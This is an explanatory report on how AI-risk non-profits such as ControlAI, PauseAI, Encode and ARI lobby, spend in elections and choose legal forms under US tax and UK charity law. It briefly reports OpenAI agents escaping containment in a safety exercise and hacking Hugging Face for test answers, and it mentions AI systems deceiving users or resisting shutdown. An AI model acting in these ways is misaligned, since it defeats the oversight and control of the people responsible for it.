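# How non-profit campaigns on technology risk lobby, mobilise the public and disclose their funding

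## The campaigns and what they ask for

Since 2023, a growing number of non-profit organisations have campaigned for legal limits on advanced artificial intelligence. Some want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at nearly all tasks. Others want a pause in training the most powerful systems, or laws that make AI companies disclose their safety measures and report accidents. Most work in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. They brief legislators, ask the public to write to legislators, march, publish open letters and occasionally go to court, much as earlier campaigners against nuclear weapons, landmines and genetically modified crops did.

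### Lobbying and election spending

Direct lobbying is asking a legislator or official to support or oppose a particular measure. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law requiring the largest AI developers to disclose how they manage safety, began with such lobbying. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, its sponsors were the non-profits Encode Justice (now Encode), the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In the California legislature, a sponsor is an outside group that backs a bill from the start and argues for it as it moves through committees.

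Grassroots lobbying asks the public to put a campaign's request to legislators or officials. The IRS, the US tax authority, describes it broadly as an attempt to influence legislation through public opinion. The rule is narrower for charities that measure their lobbying by spending. A message counts only if it refers to specific legislation, reflects a view on it and encourages the recipient to act, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Direct lobbying needs no call to action, as Alliance for Justice's *What is Lobbying Under the 501(h) Election?* (2021) explains. Under the spending-based rule, an advert warning that AI could end humanity is not lobbying if it mentions no bill and asks for no action, even if it helps a bill pass. In June 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, ran adverts in Massachusetts urging Representative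 Lori Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, ArcaMax reported. Adverts like these are grassroots lobbying if they ask viewers to contact her.

Election spending is meant to change who sits in the legislature. Much of it consists of independent expenditures, which urge a vote for or against a candidate without being coordinated with any candidate. Super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates, pay for most of them. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a super PAC called Jobs and Democracy backed Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who won a Colorado seat in the House in November 2026. Jobs and Democracy belongs to the Public First network, whose non-profit arm received $40 million from the AI company Anthropic.

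### The fear and its critics

The campaigners' case for alarm starts with the fear of losing control of AI. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* warns that superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and that no method exists to contain it. On this view, a very powerful system with a slightly wrong goal would be dangerous even without malice. Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, illustrates this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible eliminates people in the process. Stop AI, a protest group, adds that no experiment could show that a system cleverer than people will stay safe for ever, and that an AI able to do AI research might improve itself past the point where anyone could correct it. Other campaigners worry more about people using AI to make biological weapons. They all cite the chief executives of AI companies,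 who said in 2023 that the risk of extinction belonged beside pandemics and nuclear war. Since July 2026 they have also been able to cite an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the firm Hugging Face, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts.

Critics answer that talk of doom advertises the industry by making its products sound powerful, and that it distracts society from what AI does to people now. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, whose own paper the organisers of the 2023 pause letter had cited, made the second complaint. Mitchell said the letter took questionable ideas for granted and passed over harms that people already suffer. According to Gage, investors who fund the industry's political committees object that regulation protects the companies already on top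 and helps China. The Hugging Face attack weakens the complaint about distraction, because a break-in at another company is a present harm. It gives much less support to the extinction argument, because the agents were after the answers to a test, and campaigners still have to argue for several steps between that and the end of humanity.

### A ban, a pause or a set of rules

ControlAI wants an international ban on developing superintelligence but accepts continued development of narrower AI. Andrea Miotti founded the group in 2023, and it has offices in London and Washington, according to Built In's company profile, *ControlAI*. ControlAI's *About Us* lists nine staff, though the list is undated and the group has since advertised jobs in both cities. By its own count, it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the US, the UK, Canada and Germany since November 2024. More than 125 British and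 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign. It hopes to reach many more, and its *2025 Impact report* sets out plans for a presence in every G7 country.

PauseAI's demand would take effect sooner than a ban on superintelligence. A pause would stop the training of the most powerful general systems now, while a ban would let companies keep training larger models until somebody decided that the next one would be superintelligent. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and PauseAI Global operates as a federation of local groups. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes report that PauseAI has an organised presence in more than 15 countries and thousands of supporters and volunteers, on less than $600,000 in three years. PauseAI's largest protest, in London, drew 300 people.

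PauseAI proposes a treaty for all UN member states and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would have to approve every new training run above a certain size. It gives the example of one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Models that run on a phone now exceed that figure. PauseAI US, a separate body with its own leadership, emphasises hardware more and wants the government to regulate the chips that powerful AI needs.

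The ban and the pause are closer than the words suggest. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly approved. PauseAI's pause would last until somebody can guarantee safety, which nobody yet knows how to do. The campaigns differ more in method. Da Rui and Fournes imagine a ControlAI expert who persuades a member of the European Parliament, but the member does nothing because no voter has ever written to her about AI. PauseAI aims to mobilise those voters. Da Rui and Fournes say a real member, Saskia Bricmont, told them in Brussels that she agreed but needed more public support. This account of how politicians behave is plausible, but the evidence given for it is one conversation, reported in an appeal for funds.

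Stop AI wants to end AI development permanently and breaks the law in pursuit of that goal. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI, whose code of conduct requires members to obey the law, and in 2024 they set up their own group in the San Francisco Bay Area to use civil disobedience. Its members have blocked and chained the doors of AI companies. In its written proposal, the group goes well beyond opposing superintelligence and calls on governments to destroy every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. It would also cap the computation used to train any neural network at 10¹² arithmetic operations, about as many as a good laptop performs in a second. The group compares this cap to the power of a 2011 IBM computer, but that computer was rated by operations per second, whereas the cap limits total operations. Taken literally, the rule would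 forbid nearly every neural network in use.

The group's organisers disagreed in 2025 over whether to keep talking mainly about extinction. They expelled Kirchner after he struck the new leader, by that leader's account, at the height of the dispute. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned the violence. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old organiser, became the first person jailed over a protest against AI, according to International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026). Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) reported that the sentence was 14 days.

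The groups that have helped pass the most laws ask for much less. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in July 2020, while she was in high school, and it now lists a team of ten. Encode says that, besides the California law, it helped pass New York's RAISE Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and an Illinois law that requires outside audits of developers' safety practices. Other groups worked on the same bills. None of the three laws stops a company from training a more powerful model.

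Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is larger, with 38 people listed on its *Team* page, many of them former congressional or government staff. Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023 (ARI, *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*) and launched it publicly in March 2024 (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024, *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*). Carson also speaks for Public First, the network that backed Rutinel, so ARI's lobbying and the safety side's election spending share a leader.

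One of ARI's ten principles is maintaining America's lead in AI, which is hard to reconcile with a pause. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund shares that aim and also wants to protect against national security threats. Its priorities include chip manufacturing in the US and preventing malicious use. The fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research non-profit. It dates from July 2023 and had two employees and revenue of $718,870 in its first year, according to Cause IQ, a database of American non-profits.

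The Future of Life Institute campaigns under its own name for a prohibition on superintelligence and also funds other people's work. The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and two colleagues founded it in the United States in March 2014. Its first grants, from a $10 million gift by Elon Musk, went to 37 research projects. By 2021 it had an endowment of about $666 million, which makes it far richer than any of the groups above. Encode lists the institute among its funders, and Aguirre endorses ControlAI on that group's website.

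### Who opposes them

Trade associations provide much of the everyday opposition. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the California bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade bodies opposed it unless legislators amended it. In elections the main opponent is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs whose large donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network wants one federal law that would override state AI laws, which is known as pre-emption. The industry is divided, though. Anthropic gave money to the other side, and some people move between the camps. ARI's head of communications, for example, used to work for the Chamber of Progress.

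### From 2014 to the elections of 2026

In its first years the Future of Life Institute mostly held conferences and funded research, and its best-known campaign was against autonomous weapons. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which brought AI risk to a mass audience. In March 2023 the institute published its open letter, in which it asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The chief executives' statement on extinction followed in May. PauseAI, ControlAI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and ARI were all founded that year.

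In 2025 the fight moved to the American states. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Encode and a coalition of other groups opposed, and the Senate dropped it in July. California and New York then passed their laws, and in December President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation. A draft House bill revived pre-emption in June 2026 and prompted ARI's adverts in Massachusetts.

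After the Hugging Face attack, bills in Congress grew more drastic. On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, put forward the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). ControlAI and ARI both backed the bill, although they disagree about a ban, according to Lieu's office. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation closer to ControlAI's demand. It would permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for offenders, and pause advanced development until a new federal regulator had rules in place, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office.

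AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections, by Gage's count, and $44.4 million of it came from committees that favour safety rules or attack the industry's influence. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, but Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night, so it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the swing to Democrats.

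Nine days later, four non-profits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). One plaintiff, the Alliance for Secure AI, started in 2025 and was at first known for moderate proposals such as limits on chip sales to China.

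## Legal forms and the lobbying each allows

As a 501(c)(3), a US tax-exempt charity, the Alliance for Secure AI can sue AI companies and buy adverts about the dangers of AI, and it has done both. But it can spend only a limited amount on asking legislators to pass a bill, and it can't campaign for or against a candidate. A group that wants more freedom has to choose another legal form, and its donors lose a tax break.

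### Three American forms

The labels come from the US tax code. Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) from their taxable income, so a $100 gift costs someone who pays tax at 35% about $65. In exchange, the charity must limit its lobbying and stay out of elections. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) describes the election ban.

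Donors to a 501(c)(4), which the tax code calls a social welfare organisation, generally get no tax deduction. The group may lobby without limit, according to the Congressional Research Service (2010). The lobbying only has to serve the group's stated purpose, so a 501(c)(4) founded to get superintelligence banned could spend its whole budget lobbying for a ban. It may also work in elections as long as that isn't its primary activity, though the law doesn't define "primary" as a percentage. Some election spending is taxable, but the tax applies to the smaller of that spending and the group's net investment income. A group that spends its donations as they arrive has little investment income, so it owes almost no tax on its election spending.

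Donors to a super PAC get no tax deduction either. Federal court rulings in 2010 allowed super PACs to raise unlimited sums. They can't give money to candidates, and they must name their donors, which a 501(c)(4) generally doesn't have to do. Campaigns often combine the two forms. Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, formed Public First Action as a 501(c)(4) in 2025. Two super PACs work alongside it. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values supports Republicans.

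### How much a charity may lobby

By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, and the law doesn't define "substantial". A charity that exceeds this limit can lose its tax exemption and owe 5% of that year's lobbying spending, according to the IRS. Managers who approved the spending knowing that the charity would probably lose its exemption as a result can owe another 5%.

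Congress had its own doubts about this test and in 1976 added an alternative based on fixed sums, according to a Treasury document published by Tax Notes. Charities other than churches and private foundations can opt into it under section 501(h) of the tax code by filing a form at any time during the tax year. The choice stands until they revoke it.

The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the allowance as a sliding scale. A charity may spend on lobbying:

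- 20% of its first $500,000 of exempt-purpose spending
- 15% of the next $500,000
- 10% of the next $500,000
- 5% of the rest, up to a total allowance of $1 million

Exempt-purpose spending includes nearly everything a charity pays out. The Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election* lists the exceptions as investment management, unrelated businesses and certain fundraising costs. A charity may spend at most a quarter of its lobbying allowance on grassroots lobbying.

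Take a charity that spends $3 million a year. The first three steps give it $100,000, $75,000 and $50,000. The remaining $1.5 million, at 5%, adds another $75,000. It may therefore spend $300,000 on lobbying, of which no more than $75,000 can go on asking the public to contact legislators. Larger charities get a smaller share:

| Yearly exempt-purpose spending | Lobbying allowance | Of which grassroots, at most | Allowance as share of spending |
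|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 | 20% |
| $1 million | $175,000 | $43,750 | 17.5% |
| $3 million | $300,000 | $75,000 | 10% |
| $17 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 5.9% |
| $100 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 1% |

A charity that overspends on lobbying pays a 25% tax on the excess. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the overall limit and the grassroots limit are measured separately, and the tax applies to the larger overrun. Suppose a $3 million charity spends $200,000 on lobbying, half of it on adverts asking people to write to Congress. It is well within its overall limit but $25,000 over its grassroots limit, so it owes $6,250. That is a tolerable price for one urgent campaign, but a charity that habitually overspends risks its tax exemption, because the IRS also looks at lobbying over four years.

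The test favours some methods over others. It counts spending, so letters written by unpaid volunteers don't use up a charity's allowance. If a charity urges its own members to contact legislators, the Minnesota Council of Nonprofits classes that as direct lobbying, so it doesn't count towards the quarter of the allowance available for grassroots lobbying. This gives a group with a large following a reason to turn followers into members. Lawsuits don't count, because they don't seek to influence legislation. A treaty counts as legislation once the president's representatives begin negotiating it, so adverts calling for an international ban on superintelligence could start to count against a charity's allowance if talks begin.

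### Why campaigns come in pairs

Many campaigns avoid the limit by running both a charity and a 501(c)(4). The charity uses tax-deductible gifts for research and public education, and the 501(c)(4) lobbies. The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund are one such pair. According to InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, the Action Fund's Nathan Calvin thanked California's senators in a press release when they voted for SB 1047. The governor later vetoed the 2024 bill, which dealt with the safety of large AI models.

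The Action Fund spent $139,139 in 2023, according to Cause IQ. Under the 501(h) test, a charity with the same spending could have put up to about $27,800 into lobbying, including just under $7,000 for grassroots lobbying. The Action Fund could lawfully have spent the full $139,139 on lobbying, grassroots or otherwise.

The two bodies must be separate in practice as well as on paper. The Action Fund has its own tax number and files its own returns. The CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Team* lists Varun Krovi, a former congressional chief of staff, as its executive director. Paired groups can share employees and offices, but staff usually record the hours they work for each body, and the advocacy arm pays its share of salaries and rent. If the charity paid the arm's share, it would be subsidising lobbying with tax-deductible gifts, and it could be breaking the ban on campaigning if the arm were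 also working in an election.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) has a special rule for charities that give money to non-charities that lobby. Unless the charity restricts the grant to charitable work and checks how the recipient uses it, the grant counts as the charity's own lobbying, up to the amount the recipient spends on lobbying. The rule counts the recipient's grassroots lobbying first. If a charity gave an unrestricted $100,000 to an affiliated non-charity that spent $60,000 on grassroots lobbying and at least $40,000 on direct lobbying, the whole grant would count towards the charity's lobbying limit, and $60,000 of it would also count towards its smaller limit for grassroots lobbying.

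### What foundations can pay for

Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, have no lobbying allowance. The Code of Federal Regulations imposes a 20% excise tax on anything they spend on lobbying. A grant earmarked for lobbying counts as the foundation's own lobbying, so foundations don't make such grants. Congress imposed these limits on foundations in 1969, when many members thought foundations were using tax-free fortunes to meddle in politics.

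Foundations can still fund groups that lobby. A foundation may give a charity general support without specifying what the money is for, and the charity may use some of it for lobbying within its own limit. A foundation may also fund a particular project, up to the amount budgeted for work other than lobbying. If a charity budgets $500,000 for a project on AI legislation, including $100,000 for lobbying, one foundation can give up to $400,000. For a grant to a 501(c)(4), the foundation has to restrict the money to charitable work and follow up on how the group spends it.

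A campaign funded by foundation grants can therefore pay for reports, polls and expert staff much more easily than for adverts telling people to call their senator. The money for those adverts has to come from companies or from individuals who will give without a tax deduction. Anthropic gave Public First's non-profit arm $40 million without the restrictions that a private foundation would have had to impose.

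### British charities and companies

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, looks at why an organisation exists and sets no cap on its lobbying. Its *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* allows a charity to try to change the law in support of a charitable purpose, but not to have changing the law as its purpose. The Commission would turn down a group set up to oppose a new airport runway, but would accept an environmental group that opposed the government's airports policy as one part of wider work. The courts refused charitable status to an organisation that wanted to end all animal experiments, because it could achieve its aim only by changing the law. A group founded to get superintelligence banned by law looks much more like the organisation opposing animal experiments than the environmental group.

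A body that passes the test can, for a time, devote a larger share of its resources to lobbying than an American charity can. The Commission gives the example of a village preservation charity that puts all its resources into fighting one large development. By the same logic, a British charity for AI safety education could spend a whole year's budget lobbying on a single bill, if its trustees had good grounds for thinking that this would serve its purpose. An American charity spending $3 million a year could use no more than a tenth of that for lobbying.

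The British definition of political activity is wider, though, and covers attempts to change the policies of ministers, local councils and the United Nations as well as legislation. It excludes pressure on private companies, so a charity that urged an AI developer to stop training a model would not be engaging in political activity. Charities may brief MPs and publish MPs' voting records to persuade them to change their minds. They may not support a party or candidate, and they should avoid consistently enlisting politicians from only one party.

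A charity can also claim 25p from the government under Gift Aid for every £1 that a UK taxpayer gives. A non-charitable company gets no Gift Aid but is free to pursue a political purpose. The Commission accepts that some charities work alongside such a company, much as American charities do with a 501(c)(4). In Scotland, OSCR's *Charities and campaigning on political issues guidance* tells charities that campaign with non-charities to make sure their partners' links with parties or candidates don't compromise the charities' independence.

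ControlAI describes its British body as a non-profit "private company limited by guarantee". Such a company has no shareholders, only members who promise to contribute a fixed, usually tiny, sum if it fails. Many charities are companies too, so a group with this label may or may not be a charity. Safe AI London Ltd is both a company and a charity. Its objects, according to the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* entry, are to advance education in AI safety, partly by contributing to public debate. ControlAI doesn't call itself a charity, and its main demand would make it hard to register as one.

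ControlAI's *Privacy Policy* gives its registered name as Secure Future Research Ltd. Its American body is a 501(c)(4), so in both countries ControlAI has chosen the form that allows more lobbying, and neither body is a charity. The American body's entry in the Bundestag lobby register (2026), the German parliament's record of lobbyists, shows a gift of between €110,001 and €120,000 from Secure Future Research in 2025. The gift was unrestricted and made up all or nearly all of the donations in the entry. Had Secure Future Research been an American charity using the 501(h) test, it would have had to count the part of the gift that paid for lobbying against its own limit.

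### Near a British election

Election law sets further rules for charities and companies alike. A non-party campaigner is a group or person who campaigns in an election without standing as a candidate or running as a party. The rules cover material that people could reasonably think is meant to influence how they vote, whatever the group intended. At the 2024 general election, a group had to register with the Electoral Commission, the elections regulator, before spending more than £10,000 on such material. The rules covered the 12 months before polling day, so if an election is called early, they can apply to spending from before anyone knew the date.

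The Charity Commission's *Charities, elections and referendums* warns that a charity may have to register if its material could suggest to the public that particular candidates or parties support or oppose its policies. This matters to groups that collect politicians' names, such as ControlAI, which publishes a list of lawmakers who back its campaign. The list is ordinarily a lobbying tool, but if ControlAI paid to advertise it to voters shortly before an election, that could become regulated campaigning, even if the advertisement did not say how to vote.

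Parliament spent much of 2026 on changes to election law, but they had not taken effect by late November. As introduced, the Representation of the People Bill would raise the maximum civil fine for breaking the finance rules to £500,000, according to Stanford (2026) in *The Government’s Electoral Reform Proposals*. It would also let the Electoral Commission, instead of the police, deal with certain offences by local non-party campaigners. The Commons passed the Bill on 2 September, according to Unlock Democracy's *Democracy campaigners warn of missed opportunities*. Ministers had just asked the Electoral Commission to review spending limits, but in their letter they complained about the limits for parties and candidates, not those for outside groups. Kambo (2026) reported in *Loose ends* that the House of Lords was still examining the Bill on 26 November.

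## Briefing members of parliament

ControlAI is not bound by the limits on charities, and its British staff do much of their lobbying in individual meetings. They write to members of parliament they have never met, brief those who agree to talk, and ask them to publicly back a short campaign statement by name. They then encourage these supporters to speak out in their own words and, as a last step, to act in Parliament, for example by calling a debate or amending a bill.

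### From cold contact to a signature

By 5 May 2026 ControlAI's campaign had the support of 125 legislators, according to a comparison of British campaigns that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the Prime Minister's office. About three of its staff worked on this full time.

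About 48.5% of politicians who didn't already support the campaign when they met ControlAI later signed. This high rate covers only people who accepted a meeting, and those who ignored the first email were presumably less sympathetic. It also excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting began. If 48.5% of 160 meetings produced a signature, meetings account for about 78 of the 125 supporters. Unless many meetings included several politicians, more than 40 supporters must have come by another route. Emails from constituents brought in perhaps five to ten.

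ControlAI publishes its supporters' names, so anyone can check the total. An undated version of its *Campaign Statement* page lists 120 people (Kim Johnson, a Labour MP, appears twice). The list has 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of devolved legislatures, close to the figures for May. They include two bishops, the leaders of several small parties and Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. Scotland and Wales held elections two days after the count of 5 May, so some of the 25 Scottish and Welsh supporters have probably left office.

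The statement has three short paragraphs. The first cites calls by Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chiefs to make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The second contrasts specialised AI, which helps science and medicine, with superintelligent AI, which "would compromise national and global security". The third is a call for the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems.

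Labour made that promise in its manifesto for the 2024 election. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, complained in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that more than a year later the government had not introduced a bill. A Labour MP who signed the statement could therefore just be asking the party to keep its promise. ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, but the statement doesn't call for one, so its 125 signatures don't show support for a ban.

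### Lessons from 140 briefings

Leticia García Martínez leads ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers. She reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she held more than 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026, 140 of them first briefings. In 126 of those first briefings she spoke to the politician in person, and in the other 14 only to staff. MPs accounted for 42% of the briefings, peers for 35% and devolved politicians for 22%. A colleague usually came with her.

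She and her colleagues began without contacts in Parliament. She found the first ten supporters the hardest to win, because MPs were reluctant to be the first to publicly back an odd-sounding cause. From ten to about 40 or 50, the number of supporters grew in proportion to the number of briefings. After that, supporters began to introduce her to their colleagues, and MPs who saw people they trusted on the list of supporters were more willing to meet her.

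The campaign gained supporters more slowly after it passed 100 in December 2025. It reached 125 five months later, gaining about five a month, compared with about eight a month in the year before it passed 100. The most persuadable politicians may have signed first, and by 2026 the staff were also spending time on debates and amendments. The slowdown doesn't fit García Martínez's claim that the message spread "faster and faster", though that may be true of speeches and questions in Parliament.

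Before the campaign began in earnest, she showed the statement to several MPs and parliamentary staff. They all told her that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. ControlAI kept the word. She thought a handful of early opinions was too little evidence to drop the campaign's central point, although she would have changed something minor on the same advice. More than 100 politicians had signed by the time she wrote.

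Her advisers were wrong that nobody would sign. It is harder to know whether the word hurt the campaign, because ControlAI never tried a version without it. The wording also makes signing easier than her advisers may have expected, because a supporter only has to agree that eminent people have said the risk should be a priority, without predicting human extinction.

García Martínez also learned that MPs have two to five staff, deal with everything from bus services to foreign policy, and rarely have time to look for research papers. Many were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to do so. One interrupted her explanation to ask what an MP could do about it, saying that going home "very aware" would solve nothing. García Martínez now raises practical next steps much earlier.

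She expected Labour and Conservative politicians to need different arguments but found that party made little difference. It mattered more whether a politician had a background in computing, had worked on a problem that needs international cooperation, such as climate change, or had a child in the technology industry. She advises campaigners to tell every party the same thing, admit when a question is outside their expertise, and decide in advance which parts of a policy they would give up. One colleague accepted an MP's offer of coffee despite a long queue and a late start, explaining afterwards that people who rush through their talking points and leave seem to want only a signature.

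García Martínez also credits events outside the campaign. She says sexualised deepfakes made more MPs doubt that existing laws were adequate, and the pace of AI development made the subject feel less remote. Her evidence isn't enough to separate these influences from the effect of the briefings, because ControlAI didn't leave a group of politicians unbriefed for comparison.

### How it compares with eight other campaigns

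In their comparison, lgonza and a co-author rank ControlAI's parliamentary campaign among the fastest and most efficient in recent British history. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied part of the data and commented on a draft. The writers disclose all this in the post, invite criticism, and include enough figures for readers to redo the calculations.

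The eight campaigns had very different aims. Zero Hour wants a Climate and Nature Bill, and the People's Pledge wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask demanded a binding climate law. The Conservative Environment Network recruits Conservative MPs who accept some broad green principles, while the Net Zero Scrutiny Group organised Conservatives against climate targets. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, works through all-party groups of MPs and peers. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign (PSC) asked local councillors to sign a pledge. Greenpeace collected promises from 223,737 voters rather than politicians, so the table below leaves it out. The rates per staff-year use the midpoint of the post's estimates of parliamentary staff.

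| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Per month | Per staff-year | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 | 31 | Signed a statement |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | 5.8 | 23 | Signed a statement |
| Zero Hour | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 3.7 | 30 | Backed a named bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 | 22 | Backed a referendum |
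| Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 8 | Signed a parliamentary motion |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 3 years | 1.4 | 13 | Signed open letters |
| Results UK | 375 | 40 years | 0.8 | 1 | Joined all-party groups |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 | 2 | Joined a network |
| PSC pledge | 1,152 councillors | 2 months | 576 | 3,456 | Filled in an online form |

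ControlAI gained 7.8 supporters a month, more than the People's Pledge, but only because its total includes devolved politicians. At Westminster it gained 5.8 MPs and peers a month, while the People's Pledge gained 7.3 MPs. Counting only MPs, ControlAI gained about three a month. The Big Ask gained supporters faster than both campaigns, though it had 10 to 20 people working on Parliament.

The case for ControlAI's efficiency is stronger, since only the PSC, which has an online form for councillors, is clearly ahead per staff-year. Zero Hour is roughly level, with about 30 supporters per staff-year to ControlAI's 31. But the post estimates that Zero Hour had one to two parliamentary staff, and that range alone means its result could be anywhere from 22 to 45. At Westminster, where all of Zero Hour's supporters sat, ControlAI won about 23 per staff-year.

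The rates also depend on the starting date. The comparison begins in December 2024, but ControlAI says on its page about its British work that its systematic briefings began in November, and García Martínez says she began briefing politicians and asking them to sign in September. Counting from September lowers the overall rate from 7.8 supporters a month to about 6.3, and the rate per staff-year from 31 to 25.

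According to the post, ControlAI reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, while the PSC reached 6.8% of councillors. If 125 people are 8.9% of the total, there are about 1,400 parliamentarians, which is roughly the membership of the Commons and the Lords alone. The calculation therefore seems to include supporters from the devolved legislatures but not the other members of those legislatures. The 93 supporters at Westminster are about 6.6% of 1,400, slightly less than the PSC's share.

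Even correct rates would be hard to compare, because signing is politically riskier in some campaigns than in others. MPs who supported the Big Ask signed an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that the Commons hardly ever debates. Zero Hour's supporters commit themselves to a particular bill, which opponents can criticise clause by clause. The People's Pledge asked MPs to support a referendum that many party leaders opposed, and 81 Conservatives voted for one in October 2011 against their party's instructions. A campaign that asks for less should get more signatures, but each one is weaker evidence of how the signatory would vote.

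The post rates ControlAI's request as a "high" commitment, the same as Zero Hour's. It gives public backing for specific legislation as an example of a high commitment, but ControlAI's statement names no legislation. "Moderate" would be fairer, at least for Labour members who were repeating their own manifesto.

ControlAI had a more difficult subject than the other campaigns, though. When the People's Pledge began, 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Zero Hour started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. ControlAI had to explain a danger that many politicians had never heard of. Although it set no record, it did well to win the support of 93 MPs and peers with three staff.

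The post then recommends further funding for ControlAI as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. That doesn't follow from how quickly ControlAI collected signatures. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act 2008, and the post accepts that the People's Pledge contributed to a much larger change than any ControlAI has yet achieved.

### From signatures to debates and an amendment

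Two supporters raised the subject in the House of Lords in January 2026. Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a debate on 8 January and asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the parliamentary record. On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked ministers about plans for an international moratorium. He opened by thanking ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

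Lord Hunt's thanks are good evidence that the campaign helped to bring about that debate. Lord Fairfax's case is less clear, because he told the House that he had first spoken on the subject in his twenties, after reading a book called *The Silicon Idol*. ControlAI may have given him a new way to raise a concern he already had.

Neither debate committed the government to anything. Between the two debates, the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra declined to speculate about future legislation (Parallel Parliament). On 3 February Baroness Berger, another supporter, asked when superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament).

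The campaign's first attempt to change the law in the Commons was an amendment known as NC12. Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's help, and on 18 March 2026 a group of Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs proposed adding it to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, defined as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

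According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, NC12 could put the first definition of superintelligence into law. The definition covers AI that could endanger national security without human direction, escape human control and destabilise relations between countries. The power in NC12 is much narrower than a ban, because a company could keep building more capable systems until a minister decided that an emergency had arisen.

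Eleven MPs co-sponsored amendment NC12, about a quarter of the number who had signed the campaign statement. The Commons had not considered it by early May. Parallel Parliament records that the government brought the cyber security bill back on 14 May, in the new parliamentary session. This allowed the bill to continue but did not commit anyone to NC12.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Bill

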